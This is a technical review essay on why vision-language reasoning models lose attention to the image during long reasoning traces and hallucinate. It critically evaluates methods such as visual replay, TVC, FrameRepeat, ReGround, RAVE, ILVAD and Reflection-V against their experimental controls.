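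Irrelevant sentences made the models write more and answer less accurately. Adding objects to the images also lowered accuracy, but the traces stayed about the same length. In the photographs, objects associated with a different answer lowered accuracy the most, while those that fitted the correct answer lowered it little or not at all. One photograph showed a ray, which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly classified as a fish. When the researchers added a tyre, the model described the ray as a sea slug and answered "vehicle".

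A model can therefore make more visual errors without reasoning for longer. Not all of these errors are hallucinations, though. The question asks for the category of the "main object", and a model that chooses a large, clearly visible tyre may have seen everything correctly. The original photographs were 224×224 pixels and the edited ones were 1024×1024, so resolution also changes between no distractors and one. That change can't explain why accuracy kept falling as the number of distractors rose from one to four, because those images all had the same resolution.

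The visual details in a trace predicted the model's answer much better than the trace's length did. Bae and colleagues used another language model to extract these details from each trace and calculated the share that related to distractors. On the photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was more than 97% accurate when this share was below 20%, and almost always wrong when it was above 50%. Part of this relationship comes from how the share is measured, because category names such as "dog" count as details, and a model arguing for the wrong category will name it.

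They therefore tested whether the details affect the answer. After the model had finished reasoning, they blocked its final answer from attending directly to the words about distractors, and accuracy improved. Accuracy fell when they blocked the words about the correct object instead. Asking the models at the start to reason only from the main object's features had a smaller effect, raising accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

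## Is the fall in attention what causes the hallucinations?

The fall in attention is probably only part of the cause. Models do attend less to the image when they hallucinate, and showing them the image again makes them slightly more accurate. But a hallucination can also cause low attention, and a false statement in the final answer often repeats one from earlier in the trace.

The causal claim starts from a correlation. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reasoning models, including R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka. The reasoning models gave the image much less attention on 300 photographs and hallucinated more on the AMBER benchmark. But reasoning training changes a model in many ways, so the lower attention needn't have caused the extra hallucinations.

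### Three ways to get an angle wrong

If falling attention to the image causes hallucinations, attention has to fall before the false statement appears, and keeping it high while changing nothing else has to prevent some of those statements. The visual detail the model needs also can't already be in the text, because the model could then copy it from there.

Suppose a model wrongly writes 90° for angle ADB in the triangle problem. One possibility is that its attention to the diagram had fallen so far by then that it missed the label "100°" and relied on the language prior instead.

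Alternatively, the model may have begun a familiar argument about altitudes, in which 90° is the likely next step. It would then attend little to the diagram because it is completing a pattern learned from text. In that case, a shift towards the language prior causes both the low attention and the error.

The model could also misread the label as 110° in its first sentence, when attention to the image is near its peak. Every later line repeats 110°, and the answer comes out as 30°. Attention is low by the end of this trace too, but the decline does not contribute to the error.

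| Cause of the error | Attention when the error first appears | Effect of raising attention at that point and changing nothing else | Effect of correcting the earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low attention | Low | Prevents the error | Helps if the correction supplies the missing detail |
| A turn to the language prior | Low | Little | Helps if it removes whatever prompted the turn |
| An early misreading that later text repeats | High | Little | Fixes the answer |

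The causes can also combine. For example, low attention to the image might make the model more likely to rely on its language prior, which might then lower attention further.

### Showing the model the image again

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* interrupted the traces of existing reasoning models at four roughly evenly spaced points, always at a comma, full stop or line break. "Visual replay" inserted a lower-resolution copy of the image, and "focus prompt" inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image" or "I have to look back".

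Attention to the image jumped immediately after both kinds of insertion, but the plot shows only the first 250 tokens of Vision-R1's response to one MathVerse problem. Part of the jump after visual replay may also be automatic, because the researchers add up attention over all image tokens so far, and replay inserts more of them right next to the word the model is writing.

Averaged over several models and benchmarks, replay ended about 1.5% above ordinary reasoning. The paper also lists scores for two models on WeMath, Geometry3k, MMStar and HallusionBench, which average as follows:

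| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Focus prompt | Visual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The gains from replay are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that visual forgetting is "the fundamental cause" that keeps reasoning from reaching its potential. Vision-R1 gets about half of these questions wrong. If 55% of those errors are perceptual, as in the paper's error analysis, they account for about 27 percentage points, and replay recovered a net 1.3 of them. Four low-resolution copies may not be enough to undo the forgetting, but in that case the experiment can't show how much damage the forgetting does.

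The gain could also have come from something other than attention. The copy's tokens, unlike the original image tokens, can attend to the question and all the reasoning so far, so they may represent the relevant details better. The copy also arrives as a new user message, which might lead the model to reconsider its work whatever the message contains.

Inserting a blank image of the same size at the same points would test this, because it would keep the interruption and the extra tokens but add no visual information. For the focus prompt, the matching control is a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Let me continue with the solution". A more informative test would be to insert "I need to see the image" while hiding the image tokens, since any remaining improvement couldn't come from attention to the image.

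These controls would test whether showing the image again helps, but it could help even if low attention hadn't caused the original error. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers have to raise the attention weights on the existing image tokens without inserting anything. Rewarding high attention during training comes closer to this, and in the same paper it improved average accuracy by only 0.2 points over ordinary GRPO.

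### Hallucinations at moments of uncertainty

A more specific version of the claim is that attention fails at particular moments, when the model is unsure how to continue. Researchers measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

The sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one token, 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two, and 1.10 when it splits it equally among three.

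Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Uncertainty*, found that entropy is high at transition words such as "because", "however" and "wait", and that hallucinations tend to follow them. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, report the same pattern and call these words cognitive pivot points. Four people worked on both papers, so the second isn't a fully independent confirmation.

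For their case study, Qian and colleagues drew 700 questions about everyday scenes from RealWorldQA and 1,000 from MathVista. They counted a token as high-entropy if its entropy exceeded 1.0. They write in their summary that over 70% of errors come immediately after a high-entropy transition, but in their detailed results, 70% is the share of transition words that have high entropy. They also report that hallucination is three times as likely around these words as in ordinary description.

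If the 70% does refer to errors, it is less striking than it sounds. Let $x$ be the share of the text that lies near a transition. With a threefold error rate there,

$$\frac{3x}{3x + (1 - x)} = 0.7$$

and $x$ is about 0.44. Nearly half the text would then count as being near a transition, which doesn't narrow down the location of errors very much.

The order of events is also unclear, because an earlier misreading could have made the model write "However" or "Wait". Or a confusing picture could cause both the model's uncertainty and its error.

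Neither study held attention constant. Xu and colleagues found that, among high-entropy tokens, hallucinated ones had lower attention to the image on average than the others. Because both groups had high entropy, uncertainty alone probably doesn't explain the hallucinations. Something associated with low attention also matters, but it could still be greater reliance on the language prior.

Qian and colleagues found that hallucinated and correct tokens differed much more in layers 11 to 20 than in the early and late layers. In these middle layers, hallucinated tokens attended less to the image, and their attention was more spread out. The mutual information between text and image, which measures how much one reveals about the other, was also lower for hallucinated tokens.

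Their most tightly controlled comparison is a single case in which "Town" is the correct word and "Sea" is a hallucination. After layer 11, the hidden states for "Sea" are further from those of typical correct tokens than the hidden states for "Town" are. Trace length can't explain this difference, because the image, the preceding text and the position are the same for both words.

But the control is strict enough to undermine the causal reading. Given the same image and preceding text, a model computes the same hidden states and attention weights until it picks the next word. The two cases can differ only once the model has processed "Town" or "Sea", so the difference comes after the error and can't have caused it. Qian and colleagues also show weaker attention to the image for "Sea" than for "Town". That is what one would expect if the picture contains a town and no sea, because attention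 heads that respond to a sea have nothing in the image to match.

The averages over many tokens may have the same problem, depending on whether the researchers recorded attention at the step that produces a word or at the next step, which processes it. Only attention measured at the step that produces the word can reveal a cause.

### Does "let me check" bring attention back?

Qian and colleagues found that when a model's attention to the image lapses at a moment of uncertainty, the model rarely recovers by checking the image. After high-entropy transitions, the model reflected on its own in only 4 of 63 cases. When they prompted it to reflect, it corrected itself in 8 of 72. In one plotted trace, the model wrote "Let me check", but its attention to the image stayed low.

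This seems to conflict with the jump in attention after the focus prompt in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. Each attention curve comes from a single trace, so the difference could be chance. The wording may also matter, because "Let me check" doesn't mention the image and could just as well introduce a check of the algebra.

Xu and colleagues tested an even simpler cue. Whenever the model entered a high-entropy stretch, they mixed a fixed vector into its input. The vector was the average of the embeddings of three special tokens that mark the start, contents and end of an image. It is the same for every image, so it carries no information about any particular one.

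With the rest of the decoding method unchanged, adding the vector nevertheless raised R1-Onevision's accuracy on V*, a test of fine-grained perception, from 67.5% to 71.2%, and Vision-R1's from 79.1% to 81.7%. These are the best results from several strengths of the vector, so they may exaggerate the benefit.

One explanation is that the vector prompts the model to use image tokens that were already available. This would support the idea that models fail to use visual information they could still use. Another explanation is that any small disturbance, applied when the model is uncertain, helps it abandon a bad line of reasoning. Repeating the experiment with a vector unrelated to images would distinguish between the two.

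### Associative steps

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, question whether the fall in attention to the image explains the hallucinations. They point out that this attention also declines in models that don't reason, so they searched for a cause specific to reasoning.

They worked mainly with R1-Onevision-7B, which they asked to describe images in detail. They divided its traces into segments and had GPT-5 label each one as normal or "divergent" thinking, meaning that the model is making associations instead of sticking to what the image shows. For example, a model might see a dog by a door, infer that someone is about to take it for a walk, and mention a lead that isn't there. Three annotators checked the labels. Divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones.

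The labelling may partly produce this result, because an invented lead is itself a good reason for an annotator to call the passage associative. Blanking out all false statements before labelling the segments would reduce this risk.

Ma and colleagues didn't compare attention to the image between normal and divergent segments. Attention may drop whenever the model starts to speculate, so their result can't rule out low attention as the cause. But it fits well with the model turning to its language prior and writing what usually goes with dogs and doors.

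They then tried to prevent hallucinations with a score called visual entropy. For each of the $m$ image tokens, they calculate the probability $p_i(y)$ that the token's final hidden state assigns to a candidate word $y$. The score is

$$E(y) = -\frac{1}{\ln m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y) \ln p_i(y)$$

The score is meant to be low when a few parts of the image clearly suggest the word and high when the support is vague and spread out. When the score exceeds 0.5, the method treats the step as divergent and multiplies each candidate word's probability by $e^{-0.75E}$, where $E$ is that word's score. A word with a score of 1 keeps 47% of its probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

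The score ranges from 0 to 1, as the paper states, only if the $p_i(y)$ are first rescaled to add up to one across the image. Without that step, a word that no part of the image suggests would score close to 0 and receive no penalty.

Their most useful experiment applies different remedies at the same divergent steps. On Object HalBench, the sentence-level hallucination score of PixelReasoner-7B was 22.0 without intervention. Raising attention to the image with PAI, an existing method, lowered the score to 19.6, while penalizing words by their visual entropy lowered it to 15.4.

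This is the most direct evidence in these studies that attention has an effect of its own, because PAI inserts no new image or text. But the effect is modest, at 2.4 points out of 22.0. Changing how likely the model is to choose each word removed almost three times as many hallucinations, which fits with the language prior being the larger problem. A stronger or better-tuned increase in attention might have removed more, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

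Ma and colleagues also applied their penalty only during normal steps, where it barely changed the score (21.8). They take this as confirmation that divergent steps are the source of the problem. But the method defines normal steps as those with low visual entropy, so a penalty based on visual entropy can have little effect on them.

### From the trace to the answer

An early misreading can do harm only if later text carries it forward. Fang and colleagues sorted responses from R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka by whether the reasoning trace contained an invented object. When it did, most of the final answers contained one too, though a noticeable minority didn't. When the trace contained none, the final answer almost never did.

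Ma and colleagues found much the same in R1-Onevision, where the hallucination rates of the trace and the answer were correlated at above 0.96. They conclude that hallucinations in the trace carry over into the answer.

Fang and colleagues describe their analysis as causal, but they only observed which traces and answers occurred together. An easy picture with few objects tends to produce a trace and an answer that are both free of hallucinations, even if neither influences the other. Asking a model to describe an image also strengthens the correlation, because the answer largely repeats the description in the trace.

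Experiments that changed what the model could draw on when answering give stronger evidence. Li and colleagues swapped a model's notes, and Bae and colleagues blocked its answer from attending to parts of the trace. Both interventions changed accuracy, so what a model has written affects its answer, as the early-misreading explanation requires.

The results for R1-Onevision also show that low attention isn't enough to cause a hallucination. Ma and colleagues found that while the model writes its answer, the image receives less than 4% of the attention split between the image and the trace. Yet Fang and colleagues found that the model's answers almost never contain invented objects when the trace contains none. The model can therefore describe an image correctly while attending to it very little, as long as the trace it copies from is correct.

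Low attention to the image could still cause false statements within the trace, because there the model often has to report something for the first time and has no correct text to copy.

### When does the first false statement appear?

If most hallucinations began as misreadings near the start of the trace, a later fall in attention could hardly have caused them. None of these studies compares attention to the image at the first false statement with attention at its later repetitions, and the available evidence on timing is indirect.

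Xu and colleagues divided traces into five parts and masked the high-entropy tokens in one part at a time. Masking them in the earliest part reduced accuracy the most, and the effect shrank towards the end. The early part of a trace, when attention to the image is usually highest, therefore influences the answer most. A mistake there would also have more influence, but the experiment doesn't show that mistakes are more common there.

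The early-stopping results for Vision-R1 point in the same direction. For most of its errors, the model didn't have the right answer at any of the four earlier stops. If it had started well and been misled by further reasoning, it should have been right at one or more of them. Some of these errors could still have come from late forgetting, because a model that has read the picture correctly may answer wrongly if it is stopped before it finishes a calculation.

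Logical errors don't seem to trigger the misreadings. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* reports a human audit of 500 failed responses, in which a logical error came before a perceptual one in only 5. But a model can fall back on its language prior without making a logical error, for example by assuming that AD is an altitude and reasoning correctly from there.

In the test with inserted claims, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the claims less accurately the later they came in its trace, which is the best evidence that early misreadings aren't the whole explanation. A misread angle in the first sentence wouldn't explain why the model later misjudges whether a label is to the left of the triangle. Being late in a trace seems to make the model worse at using the image, unless the interruption itself causes the drop in accuracy. The test can't show whether the cause is low attention or greater reliance on language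 priors, because it didn't vary attention while keeping the text the same.

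## Can attention to the image be restored while the model is answering?

Yes, but the extra attention usually improves accuracy by only a few points. Some methods show the model the image again, and others change the attention weights directly. The benefit of either approach depends heavily on which part of the image gets the extra attention. Most of the tests used short answers, so there is less evidence on reasoning traces of several thousand tokens.

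### Reinserting the image midway

Sun and colleagues proposed Take-along Visual Conditioning (TVC) to remedy visual forgetting. It changes both how the model learns and how it answers.

For training, they insert the image again at the midpoint of each reasoning trace, with a bridging prompt such as "Let me see the image again" and a newly written description of the image. The model learns to continue from there.

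When the trained model answers a question, the software interrupts it partway through:

1. It averages each 4×4 block of image tokens into one, so 576 tokens become 36.
2. It resets the KV cache.
3. It adds the bridging prompt and the compressed image tokens after the reasoning so far, and the model continues writing.

As with visual replay, the new image tokens can attend to the earlier reasoning.

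The 72B version of TVC averaged 43.4 on five mathematics benchmarks, 3.4 points above the previous best, QVQ-72B-Preview. The differences ranged from a gain of 7.3 points on MathVerse to a loss of 0.7 on DynaMath. Since TVC was trained on QVQ's correct traces, some of the improvement could come from the filtered data rather than from reinserting the image.

Their tests on the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B separate the two effects:

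| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Average on MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse |
|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the new traces, image never reinserted | 38.3 |
| Image reinserted only in training | 41.4 |
| Image reinserted only when answering | 41.0 |
| Image reinserted in both | 43.2 |

The new data accounts for 4.4 points of the 9.3-point gain, and reinsertion for the other 4.9. Reinserting the image only in training gained 3.1 points, even though the model saw the image just once when answering. The model may have learned to use the original image tokens better, or to describe the picture a second time, as the training traces do.

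Compression made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 43.1 with a full copy of the image and 43.2 with one-sixteenth as many tokens. A rough copy may be enough for most of these problems, although compression by averaging could blur a small label such as "100°" into the lines around it. The interruption and the prompt may also account for some of the improvement, but the ablations don't include a control with a blank image or the prompt alone.

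### Repeating the most useful video frames

FrameRepeat, the method in *When Thinking Hurts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), repeats part of a video before the model starts writing and doesn't intervene during the answer itself. The idea is that important frames will keep more attention later if they start with more.

To find out which frames are worth repeating, they duplicate one frame at a time and measure how the log-probability of the correct answer changes:

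$$\Delta_i = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{video with frame } i \text{ repeated}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{original video})$$

A small network is trained to predict which frames will be most useful, given the video and the question, while the main model stays unchanged. For each new question, the network picks the highest-scoring frames and the software duplicates them in place.

On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, repeating 8 of 128 frames had the following effect:

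| Frames repeated | Average accuracy on five video benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| 8 random frames | 56.2% |
| 8 frames most similar to the question | 56.8% |
| 8 frames chosen by FrameRepeat | 58.4% |

Repeating the same number of randomly chosen frames adds only 0.4 points, so most of the 2.7-point gain comes from choosing the right frames to repeat. The network that chooses them learned from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its choices seem to transfer between models.

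The extra tokens could instead hold eight new frames. Doubling the number of distinct frames from 64 to 128 raised the average by 3.4 points. At that rate per doubling, going from 128 to 136 would add only about 0.3 points, much less than repeating well-chosen frames.

It's less clear that FrameRepeat works by reducing visual forgetting. Attention to a repeated frame still fell during the answer, though from a higher starting point. The researchers also added up the attention on both copies of the frame, so some increase was almost automatic. They measured each frame's usefulness on answers without a reasoning trace, which leave hardly any time for visual forgetting to occur.

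The gain could therefore come from a better first reading of the video. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that models mostly need the video during the first few hundred tokens. If FrameRepeat helped just as much with reasoning turned off, reduced forgetting would probably explain little of the gain.

### Knowing what to check

TVC shows the image again whether or not the model has made a mistake. ReGround, by Peng and colleagues, trains the model to choose when to look again and what to look for. The model first reasons to an answer. If it rechecks, it writes a short cue, such as a reminder to check whether two lines are parallel. The software then shows the same image in a new turn, and the model reasons again before giving its final answer.

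Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 68,477 examples, about half of which did not include a second look at the image. For the others, a larger model wrote the cues for looking again without revealing the answer. The team then used GRPO to adjust how often the model rechecks the image.

To find out how much the cue matters, they kept the points at which the model rechecked the same and changed only the wording:

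| Cue | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 68.2 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 64.7 |
| "Please look at the image again carefully" | 67.4 | 36.1 | 27.2 | 62.6 |
| Written by the model itself | 72.0 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 71.5 |
| Written by the larger model | 72.4 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 73.3 |

In one example, the model had to subtract any small yellow cylinders and blue rubber spheres from a group of ten objects. It first answered 9, which was correct. After a general instruction to look again, it decided that a cyan cylinder might be yellow and changed its answer to 8. When it was given a cue about specific objects instead, it kept the right answer.

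Peng and colleagues conclude that a second look at the image helps only when it comes with a diagnosis. Their results support this for ReGround, but the model had learned to expect specific cues, which biases the comparison in their favour. TVC's bridging prompt is as general as the non-specific cues in that comparison, yet reinserting the image only when answering still gained 2.7 points over fine-tuning alone.

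Timing might explain the difference. TVC interrupts a trace in progress, while ReGround's second look comes after the model has reached an answer. An instruction to look again at that point may suggest to the model that its answer is wrong.

Looking again too often also does harm. Peng and colleagues varied the reward for rechecking and counted how many MathVista answers changed:

| Questions rechecked | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
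|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 69.3% |
| 44.8% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 72.0% |
| 74.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 67.7% |

The last two rows show that the extra rechecking corrected no more errors but turned over three times as many correct answers into wrong ones. The model seems to recheck less often mainly because some of its fine-tuning examples don't include a second look. When the researchers left those examples out, the share of questions rechecked after fine-tuning rose from about 32% to 85%.

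The reward does little to discourage rechecking. A correct answer gets 1.0 with a recheck and 0.6 without, and a wrong one gets 0.4 with a recheck and −0.1 without. Even on a question that the model always gets right the first time, rechecking gives a higher average reward unless it turns more than two-thirds of the correct answers wrong.

They also tested whether the improvement came from the image or just from the second round of reasoning. Averaged over MathVista, MathVision and HallusionBench, ReGround gained 4.5 points over the original model. A version trained in the same two stages, but without the image in the second round, gained 2.2 points. Showing the image again therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, much as reinsertion does in TVC.

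The evidence from attention is weaker. In 98% of the 2,510 rechecked samples, attention within the image narrowed during the first round, and in 94.4% it spread out again when the image was reintroduced. But attention also narrows when a model finds the relevant detail, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its spread doesn't directly measure visual grounding.

These tests say little about long reasoning. The original model's answers averaged only 269 tokens, and the limit during reinforcement learning was 1,024.

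### Adding a learned bias to attention

Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAVE*, raise attention to the existing image tokens without inserting anything. They add a learned adjustment to each attention score before the scores become weights:

$$\tilde{z}_{t,j} = z_{t,j} + \tanh(a_t\, b_j) \quad \text{for each image token } j$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the ordinary score, and $a_t$ and $b_j$ are numbers computed from the query and the key before position encoding. The adjustment therefore depends less on the distance to the image. Scores for text tokens don't change.

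The adjustment always lies between −1 and 1, so before normalization it can scale an image token's weight by a factor of between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and $e$ (about 2.7). By default, RAVE applies the adjustment to a quarter of the heads.

RAVE requires training, so Leng and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without it. With Mistral-7B as the language model, RAVE raised the average score over nine benchmarks by 3.0 points. The gain was 4.1 points on tasks such as reading documents and charts, but only 0.9 on the three benchmarks that require more reasoning or knowledge.

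On 20 reasoning questions, the image's average attention share at the final token rose from 12.3% without RAVE to 25.3% with it, but accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks rose by less than one point.

The bias can't have directly produced all of this increase. Multiplying all the image weights in a head by 2.7 raises its image share by at most 24.5 percentage points. Only a quarter of the heads were adjusted, so this could raise the average by at most about 6 points, but the average rose by 13. The rest must come from changes elsewhere in the model, which was trained together with the bias.

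RAVE also raises attention to the image throughout the answer more than it reduces the decline. On 20 perception questions, the image's share of attention fell from 24.8% to 20.9% over the answer without RAVE, and from 39.6% to 34.7% with it. On the reasoning questions, the share in the ordinary model fell only from 12.8% to 12.3%, so there was little decline to prevent.

The benefit was smaller on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 1.0 points overall and 0.8 on the reasoning benchmarks. The versions with and without RAVE had both been fine-tuned further. The one without RAVE scored 58.2 on MathVista, compared with 68.2 for the released model in Peng and colleagues' tests. If the test conditions were similar, the fine-tuning had weakened the model, and RAVE recovered only a little of the loss. Neither of these experiments used a reasoning model.

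### Taking attention away from sinks

Raising the total attention to an image may achieve little if most of that attention goes to the wrong places. Some image tokens are attention sinks. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that attention in several vision-language models concentrates along the border of the image.

LASER, a 2026 method by Yuan and colleagues, and an earlier method called VAR both move attention from sinks to other tokens. They address a different problem from late decline, because a model can waste attention on sinks from its first word. In that case, restoring the image's initial share of attention would also restore the part wasted on sinks.

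Results for VAR, which needs no training, are mixed. In Leng and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average from 29.8 to 29.6. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, found that it reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but increased it in captions. LASER may work better, but VAR's results suggest that moving attention away from sinks isn't always enough.

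Xie and colleagues use the differences between layers to tell useful image tokens from sinks. Their method, ILVAD, also needs no training. It averages attention over the first ten tokens of the answer and marks an image token as prominent in a layer if it receives more than five times that layer's average. It then counts how often each token becomes prominent from one layer to the next:

$$S_j = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \max(P_j^{(l+1)} - P_j^{(l)},\, 0)$$

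where $P_j^{(l)}$ is 1 if token $j$ is prominent in layer $l$ and 0 otherwise. A sink tends to be prominent in nearly every layer, so it rarely switches on. Useful tokens switch on and off. Here is an invented example with six layers:

| Image token | Prominent in layers 1 to 6 | Count $S_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sink on the border | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Blank background | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Label "100°" | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |

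ILVAD rescales the counts to scores $S_j$ between 0 and 1, then multiplies each image token's attention weight by $e^{5S_j}$. For most of the models tested, it does this in half of the heads. The token with the highest score gets about 148 times its original weight before normalization, a far stronger intervention than RAVE's. ILVAD also gives more weight to earlier words that attended to the useful image tokens.

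In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ILVAD lowered the share of captions containing an invented object from 48.6% to 32.6%, with almost no change in caption length. Most of the improvement came from raising attention to the image, since the share was 34.8% without the adjustment to earlier words. Another method, VAF, raises attention to all image tokens and lowers it for the system prompt. It didn't help, as the share was 49.8%.

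This is good evidence that low attention to the right image tokens contributes to hallucination in captions. The effect was smaller in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, where the share fell from 51.6% to 45.2% in captions of about 310 tokens. The same model's accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions rose by only 0.6 points.

ILVAD may be less suited to long reasoning, because it uses the first ten tokens of the answer to identify the important image tokens. In the triangle problem, those ten might be "To find angle BAD, we need to look at triangle". If the model hasn't attended to the label at D by then, ILVAD won't strengthen attention to it later. *VisionPulse* reports that the critical image tokens change as the reasoning proceeds, so strengthening a fixed set could even pull attention away from a detail that has just become relevant.

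*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes a method that chooses an image region later, at the model's first uncertain step. It removes the attention sinks, uses the remaining attention to pick the region, and inserts a new crop of it. The choice can then reflect the reasoning up to that point, though a single crop could still miss details needed in later steps.

### What the methods cost

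Methods that change attention weights add no tokens, but they can still slow the model down. RAVE increased training time by about 10%. It also increased running time by about 17%, in an implementation that Leng and colleagues consider inefficient. Xie and colleagues report almost no slowdown with ILVAD.

Putting images back makes the input longer. FrameRepeat adds about 6% more frames and requires scoring them. TVC's compressed copy adds few tokens, but training takes 10 hours on 64 GPUs for the 7B model and about four days for the 72B model.

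ReGround has the most detailed figures. On 2,255 questions from three benchmarks, Peng and colleagues compared it with the original model and with Thyme, which writes and runs code to crop or otherwise process the image:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens, input and output | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.2% | 1,163 | 0.79 s |
| ReGround | 66.1% | 1,889 | 1.39 s |
| Thyme | 64.7% | 1,935 | 2.41 s |

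ReGround rechecked only about a third of these questions. Those took 2.31 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds for the rest. On a long trace, the added image tokens would be a smaller share of the total, but a second round of reasoning could still take a lot of compute.

A fair test of any of these methods would give the comparison model the same amount of computation. The published controls come close to this to varying degrees:

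| Method | Closest control | Gain over the control | Equal computation when answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVC | Fine-tuning on the same traces without reinsertion | 4.9 points | No |
| FrameRepeat | Repeating the same number of random frames | 2.3 points | Nearly, apart from the scoring |
| ReGround | A second round without the image | 2.3 points | No, the control has fewer input tokens |
| RAVE | The same training without the learned bias | 3.0 points with Mistral, 1.0 with Qwen2.5-VL | No, RAVE takes about 17% longer |
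| ILVAD | The unmodified model | 6.4 percentage points fewer captions with invented objects in Qwen3-VL-8B | Nearly |

The gains were measured on different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. FrameRepeat has the clearest control for computation among the methods that reinsert images, and its result on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is also one of the few for a reasoning model.

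A tougher comparison for ReGround would let the original model try again. ReGround generates about 200 extra output tokens per question on average, or roughly 600 for each question it rechecks, which is enough for two more answers of the original model's usual length. A majority vote over three of the original model's answers to the rechecked questions would show whether looking at the image again helps more than making more attempts.

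## Can training make a model keep using the image?

Training can make a model attend more to the image late in its trace and answer more questions correctly, but more attention doesn't always improve its answers. The largest gains have come from better example traces and from rewards for judging the image correctly, while rewarding attention itself has added only about a point.

The methods below change the example traces a model learns from, the reward it receives in reinforcement learning, or both. Unlike TVC, they add nothing to the input when the model answers a question.

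### Traces that return to the image

Jian and colleagues trained Reflection-V, the model they compared with OpenVLThinker, in two stages. The first stage addresses a weakness in the usual example traces. Developers often create these traces by having a vision-language model describe a picture and a text-only model solve the problem from the description. The picture is consulted only before the reasoning starts, so the traces contain no examples of going back to it for a missing detail.

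To produce such examples, Jian and colleagues had the text-only model QwQ-32B question Qwen2.5-VL-72B about each picture:

1. QwQ decides what it needs to know and asks one question about the image.
2. Qwen2.5-VL answers.
3. QwQ attempts the problem with the information it has so far. If the answer is wrong, the software discards the attempt and QwQ asks another question.

In the triangle problem, QwQ might generate a question about the angle at B, fail to solve the problem, and then generate another about the angle at D. Jian and colleagues dropped the problems that QwQ solved after one question. A language model then edited the other exchanges into continuous traces, adding phrases such as "Let's check the image again".

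They also trained a version on the usual kind of traces, written from image descriptions for the same source problems. Over five benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 56.5 with the new traces and 52.2 with the usual ones. It averaged 52.6 when they skipped the traces and went straight to reinforcement learning, so the usual traces didn't help. This is close to a direct test of whether learning from text-only reasoners makes models neglect the image. However, it compares only accuracy, and the two sets of traces may differ in length and quality as well as in how often they return to the image.

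### A reward for late attention

In the second stage, Jian and colleagues use GRPO with an extra reward for attention that lasts. For a correct answer with a trace of $T$ tokens, the reward is

$$r_v = \frac{\sum_{t > T/2} W_t}{\sum_{t < T/2} W_t}$$

where $W_t$ is the mean attention weight per image token, in the last layer only. A wrong answer gets $r_v = 0$. The total reward is

$$r = r_a + 0.5\,r_v + 0.1\,r_f$$

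where $r_a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_f$ rewards the required format. If the image's average share falls from 0.30 in the first half of a correct trace to 0.06 in the second, the ratio is 0.2 and the model earns an extra 0.1. If the share falls only to 0.15, it earns an extra 0.25.

Removing each component in turn gave these results for the 7B model:

| Version | MMMU | Average of five benchmarks |
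|---|---|---|
| Full Reflection-V | 61.33 | 56.4 |
| Without the attention reward | 60.10 | 55.2 |
| Without the example traces | 58.81 | 52.6 |
| Without either (ordinary GRPO) | 58.03 | 51.8 |

The example traces account for most of the improvement. Used alone, they raised average accuracy by 3.4 points, while the attention reward alone raised it by 0.8. Combining the reward with the traces added another 1.2 points. The reward's effect was small, but it improved accuracy on all five benchmarks in both the 3B and the 7B model, with and without the example traces.

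Even after training, Reflection-V's attention to the image in the last layer fell to 30–40% of its initial level over 500 tokens, compared with less than 10% in the base model. The training reward increases with late attention to the image in this same layer, so the slower decline shows that the reward worked as designed, but it doesn't show that the model's visual perception improved.

Jian and colleagues also present a trace in which attention rises sharply as the model writes "Let's check the image again". Another of their examples shows that such a check does not guarantee an answer consistent with the model's reasoning. Reflection-V was asked where the Sun could be in a diagram of an elliptical orbit. It rechecked the image and wrote that point B could not be a focus of the ellipse, but still chose B, the correct answer.

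On HallusionBench, Reflection-V-7B scored 53.9 and its base model 49.5. Jian and colleagues add that other reasoning models hallucinate more than the base model, citing scores such as 41.7 for R1-Onevision. But in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, R1-Onevision scored 2.5 points above the same base model on this benchmark. Scores vary this much between test set-ups, so comparing them across papers is risky.

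The method also worked on InternVL3-14B, a larger model from another family. Jian and colleagues measured an average of 63.4 after training it with their method, compared with 61.1 for ordinary GRPO. That experiment didn't separate the effects of the example traces and the attention reward.

### A reward for correct perception

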